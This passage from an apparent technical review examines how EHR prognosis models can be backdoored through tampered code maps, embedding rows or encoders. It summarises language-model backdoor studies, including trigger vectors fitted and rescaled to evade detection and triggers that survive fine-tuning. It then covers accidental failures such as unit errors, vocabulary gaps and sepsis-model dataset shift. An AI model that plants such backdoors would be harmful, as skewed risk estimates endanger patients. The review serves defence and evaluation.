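Changing one line of the code map affects every patient whose record contains the code on that line. Suppose someone edited ETHOS's drug table so that metformin produced the code for a vitamin. The chart of the 46-year-old woman in the earlier example would still list metformin, but the model would process a history of diabetes without drug treatment. Accidental mapping errors have the same effect. An attacker who controls only the map can replace one existing token with another, so any estimate the model gives is one it would also give for some other, untampered history.

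Raising the bin boundaries (the decile cut-points) for lactate might change the woman's Q9 result to Q6, along with similar results in every other patient. Such a broad change is more likely to show up in routine calibration checks than a change to one rare code. Its effect would also be hard for the attacker to predict. In the published ETHOS trajectory, a Q9 lactate result lowered the patient's estimated risk, so replacing it with a middling value might have raised the estimate.

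Editing the embedding table gives an attacker finer control, because the new values in a row don't have to match those of any existing token. Changing the encoder gives the most control, because its weights determine how tokens affect one another. An attacker who retrains it can make the output depend on a combination of tokens that are each harmless alone.

Research on language models shows that attackers can insert a backdoor without changing the main weights. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that inserts triggers by editing the tokeniser's embedding dictionary according to fixed rules, with no training, and reports tests on nine models. *BadTemplate* (2026) puts the backdoor in a text template that developers ship with the tokeniser. ETHOS has no such template, but a hospital that writes out patient histories for a chat model would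 probably use one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokeniser manipulation as a supply-chain weakness. A hospital that verifies only the model weights file would miss changes to these other files.

### A worked example with four codes

The effect of changing one row is easy to calculate in a toy model where each code has a single score. The model averages a patient's scores, subtracts 3 and applies the logistic function from the prediction head described earlier. One patient has three codes with scores of 6, 5 and 4, and a rare fourth code with a score of 0. The attacker changes the rare code's score to −20.

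| Patient | Average score | After subtracting 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four codes, original model | 3.75 | 0.75 | 68% |
| All four codes, tampered model | −1.25 | −4.25 | 1.4% |
| First three codes only, either model | 5 | 2 | 88% |

The patient with the rare code now looks safe. Patients without the code get the same estimates as before, because the model never looks up the changed score for them. If one patient in 10,000 has the code, a test on 5,000 randomly chosen patients has about a 61% chance of including no one with it. In that case, AUROC, AUPRC and calibration would be identical before and after the attack.

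Averaging also limits the attack. The median patient in Stibbe and colleagues' dataset had 337 tokens. If such a patient's scores also averaged 3.75, changing one score from 0 to −20 would lower the risk only from 68% to 67%. To lower the risk to 1.4%, the attacker would need a score of about −1,685, which would be conspicuous in the table.

### How a real transformer differs

A transformer calculates each token's weight from the token vectors instead of weighting all tokens equally, so a changed row can affect both the token's weight and what it contributes. If the rare code in the toy model received half the total weight, the weighted average would fall to about −8 even in a history of 337 tokens. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports this kind of shift in backdoored transformers, whose trigger tokens draw attention away from the rest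 of the input. A long history therefore protects a patient less than the averaging model suggests, although experiments on text show that length still matters.

Each token also has a vector of hundreds of numbers instead of one score. The vector's direction can matter more than its length, and transformers usually rescale vectors as they pass through the layers. An attacker can therefore look for a harmful direction and keep the vector's length normal. The effect is less predictable than in the toy model because later layers combine the vector with the rest of the patient's history, so the same vector may affect different patients differently.

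In a generative model such as ETHOS, the tampering might affect even patients whose records don't contain the code. If a simulated future includes the tampered code, the changed row influences every later event in it. Some generative models also use the embedding table to calculate the probability of the next token, so a changed row could make the code more or less likely to appear in anyone's simulated future. These effects would probably be small for a rare code, but other patients' estimates would no longer be guaranteed to stay identical.

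### Changing one word's vector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, carried out the attack on BERT language models already trained to classify text, mostly reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they chose a rare, meaningless string of letters as the trigger and replaced only its vector, which accounts for 768 of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters.

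Yang and colleagues found the new vector by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to bring the output closer to a target. They inserted the trigger into passages of text and adjusted only the trigger's vector until the model gave the chosen answer. They also rescaled the vector to its original length so that a search for unusually long vectors would not find it.

The version without task data used passages from a general collection of Wikipedia text. The attacker needed no reviews or labels, because a vector that controls the output in almost any text will also control it in a review. The attacker did need the finished model, including the small classifier that produces the answer.

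| Test data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film-review texts) | 100% | 92.55% | 92.55% |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 98.61% | 93.58% | 93.57% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99.94% | 97.03% | 97.00% |

The untampered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 9% of the same inputs, so the changed row accounts for nearly all the attack's success. The tiny losses in accuracy probably come from reviews that happen to contain the trigger, since the two models give identical outputs for any other text.

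Retraining the whole model on the same Wikipedia passages reduced accuracy on clean texts to 62% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDb, the latter no better than guessing between two answers. Any test would show that such a model was broken. By changing only one row, the attacker preserves the model's normal performance without needing data to check it.

Text length affected the results. Yang and colleagues inserted one trigger per 100 words, so a typical IMDb review contained two or more. When they fitted the vector on passages of fewer than 50 words, the attack worked well on SST-2 but poorly on the longer reviews. Fitting it on passages of more than 200 words raised the success rate above 90% on both longer datasets. An attacker targeting a patient with hundreds of recorded events might likewise need a code that appears repeatedly.

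The team also planted five triggers in one model, each leading to a different class on a five-point scale. All five worked almost every time, and accuracy on inputs without triggers stayed at 54.59%. An attacker would face a similar problem with a prognosis system that has five risk levels, such as ARES. But ARES calculates its levels from simulated futures, so the result may not carry over.

### A backdoor in the encoder

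Yang and colleagues' data-free attack targeted a model whose task was already fixed, but a supplier of an EHR foundation model may not know what its customers will predict. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor in language models for use when the eventual task is unknown.

BERT summarises a whole text in one output vector, which users pass to their own classifier. Shen and colleagues trained the model so that any text with the trigger produces a fixed vector chosen in advance. They also penalised the model for differing from a frozen clean copy on ordinary text. The attack needs no labels because it controls only the vector, and the user's classifier produces the final answer.

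Suppose one trigger always makes the encoder produce the vector *v* and another makes it produce −*v*. A hospital trains its own weights *w* and constant *b* for the logistic prediction head described earlier. If w·v is 3 and *b* is −1, every patient with the first trigger gets a risk of 88% and every patient with the second gets 1.8%, regardless of the rest of their histories. The supplier cannot know in advance which trigger will give the high estimate, but can find out by trying both on the finished system.

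False alarms may be harder to produce when the outcome is rare, but an attack that causes missed detections would still work. If *b* were −5 and everything else stayed the same, the two risks would be 12% and 0.03%, so perhaps neither patient would reach the alert threshold.

Shen and colleagues measured the backdoor's effectiveness by how many copies of the trigger a text needed before its classification changed. In one comparison, they fine-tuned models for nine text tasks. One copy was enough for SST-2, Amazon reviews needed 1.3 on average, and spam messages, which were on average 38 times as long as the SST-2 texts, needed about six.

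### What swapping the embedding tables showed

Shen and colleagues then checked which part of the model contained the backdoor. They swapped the embedding tables of a clean and a backdoored BERT to make two hybrids, and ran 200 clean texts and 200 texts with triggers through all four models. They compared the output vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

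| Hybrid model | Similarity to backdoored model, texts with triggers | Similarity to clean model, texts with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered table, clean encoder | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Clean table, tampered encoder | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The hybrid with the tampered encoder behaved just like the backdoored model, even though it had a clean embedding table. The other hybrid processed the triggers as ordinary text. On clean texts, all similarities were between 0.97 and 1.00, so normal use would not have revealed the difference.

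A hospital that inspected only the embedding table would therefore miss this backdoor, and replacing the table with a trusted copy would not remove it, because the encoder had learned to respond to the trigger's ordinary vector. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, left the encoder untouched, so restoring the original embedding row would remove their backdoor completely. An inspection has to cover the embedding table, the encoder, the code maps and the bin boundaries.

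The swap used one backdoored model with nine triggers, and other training methods could split the backdoor between the table and the encoder. Even so, this example shows that a model with a normal table can still be unsafe.

Attention maps gave a clue to how the backdoored encoder responded to its trigger. In one example, the trigger had two tokens. From the seventh layer onwards, the position that produces the summary vector gave high weight to the trigger's first token, which it did not do in the clean model. But inserting that token without the second, however often, did not activate the backdoor.

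This detail matters for tokenisers that split medical codes. In ETHOS, all type 2 diabetes diagnoses share the token E11, so changing its row would affect a large group of patients and might be noticed. A tampered encoder, however, could respond only to E11 followed by a specific second token, or to two unrelated codes in the same history. No single row would then look suspicious, and testing tokens one at a time would not activate the backdoor.

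### Whether a hospital's own training removes the backdoor

Hospitals often train a supplied model further, which could overwrite a backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested this with 3 rounds of fine-tuning on clean reviews, and their one-row backdoor still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The attacker in these tests had either the user's own dataset or a similar one. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a vector made without any task data would survive fine-tuning.

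Fine-tuning removed Shen and colleagues' encoder backdoor only when there was enough clean data. Most triggers kept working with small fine-tuning sets and weakened once the set reached 128,000 texts. With 512,000 texts, the backdoor stopped working. Repeating the same 8,000 or so examples for 25 rounds weakened the triggers at first, but then the effect levelled off. Similarly, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one round of clean fine-tuning of 17 backdoored language models left the average attack success rate at 99%.

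Few hospitals could assemble half a million suitable patient histories, and even MIMIC-IV has fewer than 300,000 usable timelines. The comparison is rough because a patient history and a product review contain different amounts of information, but fine-tuning on a few thousand local patients would be a weak defence.

The problem is worse for rare codes, because ordinary training changes a token's row only when the token appears in the data. If none of a hospital's training patients has the code, fine-tuning leaves its row almost exactly as the supplier delivered it. A hospital that freezes the encoder and trains only a prediction head, as Pang and colleagues did in their comparison of foundation models, does not change the encoding layer at all.

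The same problem arises when a supplier runs the encoder as an online service and customers train only their own final layers. *Is Embedding-as-a-Service Safe?* (Bagwe, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor for language-model services of this kind and reports that it worked across various user tasks. An embedding table can also be shared separately from its model. *MedRep* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides vectors for medical concepts that different EHR foundation models can use, partly so that the models can process codes missing from their original vocabularies. This helps hospitals with different coding habits, but it also means one altered row could end up in several otherwise unrelated models.

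### The nearest biomedical evidence

Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, planted backdoors in three transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. One of them, GeneFormer, ranks a cell's genes by activity and reads the ranking as a sequence, so its input is somewhat like a list of medical codes.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
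|---|---|---|---|
| GeneFormer | 0.862 | 0.857 | 100% |
| scGPT | 0.968 | 0.962 | 97.6% |
| scBERT | 0.966 | 0.968 | 100% |

For scGPT, the team altered 5% of the cells in the fine-tuning data and gave them a false cell type. The trigger included setting all weak gene activity to zero. Like the missing-value trigger of Joe and colleagues, this hides a signal in the pattern of absent values.

The experiment shows that pretrained biomedical models can learn a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about direct tampering with an encoding layer, because Feng and colleagues planted the backdoors by poisoning the fine-tuning data. They did not edit an embedding table or test whether a backdoor survives further training by another user.

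Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, studied an earlier stage, the pretraining of models that generate DNA sequences. They inserted short DNA motifs as triggers into a small share of the training data and replaced the DNA after each one with a fixed sequence. The models learned to produce that sequence when the trigger appeared. No trigger worked when less than about 0.35% of the training data was poisoned, but five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked almost every time once the poisoned share reached 1%. Performance on ordinary DNA stayed the same.

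The sixth combination failed because of the tokeniser. GENERator, one of the two models, reads DNA in blocks of six letters. The failed trigger ended in the third most common of the 4,096 possible blocks, which appeared about 31 million times in the training data. There were only about 27,000 poisoned examples, so the training data contained far more examples of the block's normal continuations. A similar trigger worked in the other model, a small version of Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time.

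Medical codes could behave the same way. The tokeniser may split a rare diagnosis into common tokens, and poisoned training data would then have to compete with every ordinary use of those tokens.

Shen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because they made "the" a working trigger even though it appeared 40,124 times in the clean fine-tuning data. The results probably differ because the attackers had different amounts of control. Koilakos and colleagues could only add examples to a huge collection, whereas Shen and colleagues set the training objective and chose the ratio of clean to poisoned text. Their encoder also reacted to "the" only when the word appeared often enough in one text. Someone who controls an encoder's training is therefore less restricted to rare tokens than someone who only contributes data.

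After one letter of the trigger was changed at random, the DNA backdoors still activated in 26% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and trigger. If a backdoor in a prognosis model similarly responded to codes related to its trigger, it could affect patients whom the attacker never meant to target, and it would be easier to discover.

Another experiment in the same study trained a logistic regression on top of a frozen pretrained model, a design that hospitals also use. The classifier was trained to recognise harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Reversing all the training labels for one region of the gene lowered the AUROC there from 0.849 to 0.415, so the classifier tended to rank harmless variants above harmful ones. The attack required reversing a large share of the labels, since the AUROC was still 0.817 when 20% of the region's labels were reversed.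 The pretrained model was not tampered with, so this result concerns the prediction head.

### Would the attack work on medical codes?

No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in the embedding table or encoder of a prognosis model that takes structured medical codes as input. Ye and colleagues changed only patient records, as did *SurvAttack*, and Joe and colleagues poisoned measurements rather than codes. Lyu and colleagues came closest because they controlled the training of transformers, but their models took clinical notes as input.

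The attack faces no obvious technical barrier, because a code-based transformer uses its embedding table and encoder the same way BERT does. Several features of medical codes could make the attack more or less effective.

A small vocabulary mostly helps the defender. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained has 4,509 tokens, so a hospital could add each one in turn to the histories of 1,000 test patients and look for sudden changes in predicted risk. This would take about 4.5 million predictions. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check for rare words. Pairs of tokens are much harder to cover, because there are about 10 million of them and testing them all would take about 10 billion predictions. A tampered encoder could also be triggered only by a combination of three tokens, which this test would miss.

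Rare codes help the attacker because tests on clean data and local training data seldom include them. Their vectors may also look odd in an untampered model, because training included too few examples to place them well, and this could make tampering harder to spot. Some design choices reduce this advantage. ETHOS, for example, leaves out rare laboratory tests and splits diagnoses into shared pieces, so it has fewer rare tokens.

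An attacker can add a meaningless string to a note without making any medical claim. Diagnosis codes have fixed meanings, so a false code adds a disease to the patient's record. It may contradict the rest of the chart, change a bill or prompt a question from a doctor. Fixed meanings also let a defender compare the vectors of related codes. The vector for one complication of diabetes should usually resemble the vectors for related complications, so an altered vector may stand out if the code is common enough to have a well-trained vector.

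On the other hand, standard codes mean the same thing in every hospital that uses them, so one trigger could work wherever the supplier sells the model. Chronic conditions also tend to appear repeatedly in a patient's record, which could offset dilution by a long history. And because real patients already have these codes, an attacker could choose a disease and lower the estimated risk of everyone who has it. Nobody would need to insert a trigger, and the charts would be accurate. One sign of such an attack would be that patients with that disease kept dying or deteriorating after low estimates. For a rare disease, a single hospital might need years to see enough cases to notice.

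## Failures that need no attacker

Published evaluations document many accidental failures in prognosis models, whereas tampering is so far known mainly from experiments. Some of these failures begin in the encoding layer, and others arise when patients, clinical practice or the meaning of a recorded event differ from those in the training data.

### Codes the model has never seen

Most EHR foundation models have a fixed vocabulary, with one row in the embedding table for each token that occurred in training. A code without a row cannot enter the model, so the software typically drops it. The model still returns an estimate, and the clinician cannot tell from it that part of the record was left out.

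A model can miss much of the data from a new site if its vocabulary lacks the codes used there. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) applied CLMBR-T-Base, the model pretrained on Stanford records, to UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model's vocabulary has 26,249 codes. UK Biobank had 50,702 different codes, and only 7,969 of them (16%) could be mapped to that vocabulary. The mapped codes covered 25% of the recorded events.

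The same thing can happen inside one hospital. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) wrote out the records of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) using the hospital's own naming system and OMOP, a standard that many research databases use. The OMOP version contained 19,686 different event descriptions and the local version 523,724, but only two appeared in both. If a hospital develops a model on its research database and then connects it to the live record system, the model could therefore recognise almost none of the event descriptions, even though the hospital's patients have not changed.

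Even when two hospitals use the same data standard, a model trained at one may lack tokens for many events recorded at the other. Many models combine a test and its result range into one token, so they have no token for a familiar test with an unfamiliar combination of attributes. Guo and colleagues trained a model of this type at SickKids and applied it to MIMIC-IV. Both datasets were in the OMOP format, but the model had no token for 69% of the MIMIC-IV events.

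Code systems also change. Columbia University's records run from 1986 to 2023 and contain both ICD-9 and ICD-10 diagnoses. Pang and colleagues converted the older codes with an official US table. When an old code had several ICD-10 matches, they chose the most frequent, and they dropped old codes the table did not cover. These choices are reasonable, but if an old code covered two conditions, a patient who had the rarer one now has the more common one in their history. Nobody could spot this error from the converted record, because the new code is valid.

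### A normal creatinine in the wrong unit

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so its level rises when they fail. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and many others use micromoles per litre (µmol/L). A normal result of 1.0 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L.

Suppose a model divides creatinine results into deciles, as ETHOS does with lab results, using cut-points learned from values in mg/dL. If a new data feed sends results in µmol/L without converting them, the tokeniser reads 88.4 µmol/L (1 mg/dL) as 88.4 mg/dL, far higher than even severe kidney failure produces, and assigns it to the top decile. All other patients' creatinine results from that feed are also assigned to the top decile.

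| True creatinine | Correct token | µmol/L sent to a model that expects mg/dL | mg/dL sent to a model that expects µmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg/dL (44.2 µmol/L) | Low decile | Q10 | Q1 |
| 1.0 mg/dL (88.4 µmol/L) | Middle decile | Q10 | Q1 |
| 5.0 mg/dL (442 µmol/L) | Q10 | Q10 | Q1 |

The error in the last column is probably more dangerous, because a patient with failing kidneys gets the same token as someone with an unusually low result. An error in either direction stops the test from distinguishing between patients at all. AUROC might fall only a little, since the model has plenty of other information, while predicted risks shift up or down across the whole hospital.

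A simple range check would catch this example. It would be less useful for body weight, because 70 kg is about 154 lb and both numbers are plausible in either unit. (An example record in the paper by Hegselmann and colleagues gives a weight of 1,801 ounces, or about 51 kg.) Some results can't be checked because they are incomplete. In the Columbia data, 5.3% of laboratory results had no unit and 14.3% had no numerical value. Pang and colleagues kept these tests in the patient's history but marked their values as missing. They converted the other results to each test's most common unit where they could.

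### Replacing the vocabulary with text

Guo and colleagues' model, PORTER, takes each event as a short text description, such as "Measurement: creatinine", instead of an entry from a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder pretrained on biomedical terms turns each description into a vector, and a transformer processes the sequence of vectors. Two names for the same test should get similar vectors, so the model can process a name that never occurred in its training data.

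Numerical results take a separate route. When the laboratory supplies a normal range, PORTER converts the result to its position within that range:

position = (result − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, with a normal range of 0.6 to 1.1, has the position 0.8. In µmol/L the result is 88.4 and the range is 53.0 to 97.2, which also gives 0.8. The unit cancels out as long as the result and the range use the same one. If a feed paired 88.4 with the range in mg/dL, the position would be about 176, which PORTER caps at 3. When there is no range, PORTER uses ln(1 + |result|)/7 instead, which depends on the unit: it gives 0.10 for a result of 1.0 and 0.64 for 88.4.

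The main comparison was with a fixed-vocabulary model that had the same transformer and training schedule. The scores are mean AUROCs over 74 prediction tasks at SickKids and 36 on MIMIC-IV.

| Test data | PORTER | Fixed-vocabulary model | Fixed-vocabulary model trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids, OMOP names | 0.884 | 0.884 | Same model |
| SickKids, local names | 0.848 | Could not run | 0.873 |
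| MIMIC-IV | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

Guo and colleagues describe the second row as recovering 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the local names. This overstates the recovery, because guessing scores 0.5. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, PORTER recovered about 93%. A version that gave every description a random vector, and so had no information about which names meant the same thing, still reached an AUROC of 0.780, or 89% by the original measure. It presumably relied on the timing and numerical results, which the change of names did not affect.

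The MIMIC-IV result is unusual because the fixed-vocabulary model lost 69% of the events but had an AUROC only 0.013 below PORTER's. A respectable AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a model is receiving the whole record. Medical records contain a lot of repeated information, which may explain part of this result. The team also trained new prediction heads on MIMIC-IV patients, and a new head can adapt to whatever information is left. A hospital that buys a model with an already trained head would not have that advantage.

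Hegselmann and colleagues wrote each patient's history as plain text, listing the most recent occurrence of each code with its value and unit where available. A general language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converted the text into a vector, and a logistic regression made the prediction from that vector. They compared this method with CLMBR-T-Base on EHRSHOT, a benchmark of 15 tasks on 6,739 Stanford patients, and on 25 tasks in UK Biobank.

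| Method | Average AUROC, EHRSHOT | Average AUROC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model vectors | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Event counts with decision trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The language model matched CLMBR-T-Base on Stanford's patient records, even though only CLMBR-T-Base had been trained on them. In UK Biobank, the language model was significantly better on six tasks and indistinguishable on the other 19. When the team restricted it to the 16% of codes that CLMBR-T-Base could also use, its average score fell to 0.743. The codes that CLMBR-T-Base could not use therefore account for roughly half of the difference between the two models.

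The language model took almost 22 hours to encode the EHRSHOT examples, over 200 times as long as CLMBR-T-Base, which took about six minutes. PORTER needs much less computation because it encodes each description once and reuses the vector for every patient. Guo and colleagues estimate that a whole-record text method needed 329 times as much computation as PORTER across their 74 tasks. PORTER also scored higher (0.884 against 0.863).

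Writing numbers as text is another weakness. A version of PORTER that included numerical results in the text descriptions had a mean AUROC of 0.801 on MIMIC-IV, slightly below the 0.804 of a version with no numerical results.

Text descriptions do not entirely remove the mapping problem, because PORTER depends on accurate descriptions and reference ranges. It produces a vector even when a description is misleading. With a fixed-vocabulary model, someone could at least monitor the number of dropped events. An attacker could also edit the description table, as they could the code map.

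### The Epic Sepsis Model in other hospitals

A model can receive every event correctly and still fail because of dataset shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. The patients may be older or sicker. Clinical practice may also differ, for example if one hospital orders a lactate test for every patient with a fever and another only for those who look very ill.

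The best-studied example is Epic's model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression with fixed weights, so every hospital ran the same formula. Several external validations, including one by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), found that it was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and that its risk estimates were badly calibrated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that published AUROCs for that version range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

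Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on local patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

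Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version performed better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The first version's variation across sites is clearer evidence of dataset shift because its formula was the same at every site.

The alert threshold did not transfer between sites either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. If the first site had used a threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

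Two other groups evaluated the second version in 2026 while hiding its scores from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadapted version at Tufts Medicine. All three teams used versions of Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines signs of organ failure with evidence that doctors suspected an infection.

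| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Trained or tuned locally | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUROC per prediction (time horizon) | 0.75–0.85 (12 hours) | 0.84 (8 hours) | 0.62 (8 hours) |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 60% | 82% | 62% |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |

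The per-encounter results agree well, and even in the best case, about three quarters of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

### Why one model has an AUROC of both 0.86 and 0.62

The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as one prediction. An encounter-level analysis uses one score per stay, usually the highest. A prediction-level analysis evaluates each score as it arrives by whether sepsis followed within a set time, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

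At Tufts, the first method, which scores whole encounters, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for every correct one, while the second gave 0.62 and 24. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the encounter-level result is too optimistic. For patients with sepsis, the method uses only the eight hours before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm.

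The gap between 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham is harder to interpret. Local training may account for some of it. The methods also differ. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged them. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, and the model's scores were highest at the start of the stay. Pooling all hours credits the model for scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, but averaging hourly AUROCs does not.

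Hospitals often silence repeat alerts so that staff get fewer interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm early on, and the silence that followed blocked the later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues simulated the same policy and found far fewer alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate.

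### Which patients the average hides

At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the overall score therefore comes from telling seriously ill patients apart from people who were about to go home.

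This probably also explains some of the variation between the four health systems. The two with the highest AUROCs had a median stay of about five hours. The other two, both large specialist centres, had median stays of roughly a day and saw more sepsis that began after admission. Wong and colleagues suspect that such cases are harder to predict. The results at Mass General Brigham fit this, with an AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

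Age mattered most in the subgroup results from Tufts.

| Group at Tufts | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases flagged | Patients without sepsis flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

Using the same threshold for all patients misses about two thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raises false alarms for about a third of the old patients without it. The model would appear to work best for the young if judged by AUROC alone.

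Differences by race looked small or favoured minority patients. At Tufts the AUROC was 0.84 for White patients, 0.85 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Dutta and colleagues found 0.88, 0.91 and 0.92 for the same groups. Wong and colleagues found no disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates between groups would produce.

These comparisons cannot account for sepsis that doctors missed. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised goes into the data as "no sepsis". If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, a model that misses the same patients will look accurate. At Tufts, the recorded sepsis rate was 1.9% for Black patients and 3.9% for White patients. The Black patients may have been younger or healthier, or doctors may have missed more of their cases, and the published figures are not enough to separate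 these explanations.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to measure hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

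### Records that reveal what clinicians already suspect

The effect of the lactate order on ETHOS's estimate is an example of leakage, because the model returns the clinician's own suspicion as a prediction. Such a prediction may be accurate but gives that clinician no new information. The first Epic model had the same flaw more obviously, since it used antibiotic orders as an input.

Evaluators can test for leakage by discarding every prediction made after the first sign that clinicians suspected the disease. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

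Leakage may not account for the whole drop. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, so the filter may have left a group of patients who had sepsis more often and were harder to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues also found no loss when they discarded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. That result is weak evidence about Sepsis-3, because the definition already sets the onset of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics.

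Wong and colleagues ran a milder version of the test. For patients with sepsis, they moved the onset time back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four sites, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. The model's second version seems to provide some real warning. But neither test fully excludes the influence of clinicians' suspicion, because the model's inputs include nurses' assessments and procedures, and a worried nurse may check a patient more often well before a doctor orders anything.

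### Gaps that reflect access to care

An entry can be missing from a health record for several reasons. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, points out that a laboratory test may be missing because a clinician thought it unnecessary, and that clinics may record a diagnosis only when they need it for billing. When clinics do this, a disease's apparent prevalence depends partly on who pays for care.

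The record of the 46-year-old woman in the invented example had no entries for 1.4 years. She may have been well, or she may have lost her insurance and stopped taking metformin. ETHOS represents the gap with the same three time-gap tokens in both cases. If most people with long gaps in the training data were healthy, the model will tend to treat her as healthy too.

Pang and colleagues looked for this effect by dividing patients into three groups according to how many days a year they had contact with the health system. They measured how much each model's performance differed between the groups and ranked the models from the smallest difference to the largest. Models based on simple event counts ranked worst, averaging 7.1 out of 8 when training data were plentiful. The foundation models averaged between 3.5 and 4.7. Pretraining on millions of patients seems to help with sparse records,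 but ranks do not show how large the remaining differences are. For several tasks, including predicting death in hospital, the study also required at least two years of earlier records, which excluded many of the people with the least access to care.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score from its sepsis model during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare and 30% at the University of Michigan. How quickly a hospital can draw and process blood depends on its staffing, its laboratory and how crowded it is.

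These exclusions make the published sensitivity higher than the sensitivity for the hospital as a whole. The model flagged 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, because the model gave no usable warning about them, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Once clinicians act on a model's estimates, their treatment changes the outcomes later used to test it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of sepsis without extra treatment. Clinicians give them extra treatment, which halves the risk, and 15 develop sepsis. The model now seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these records, it will estimate a 15% risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 20%, those patients will not trigger an alert or receive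 the extra treatment, and 30 in 100 will develop sepsis.

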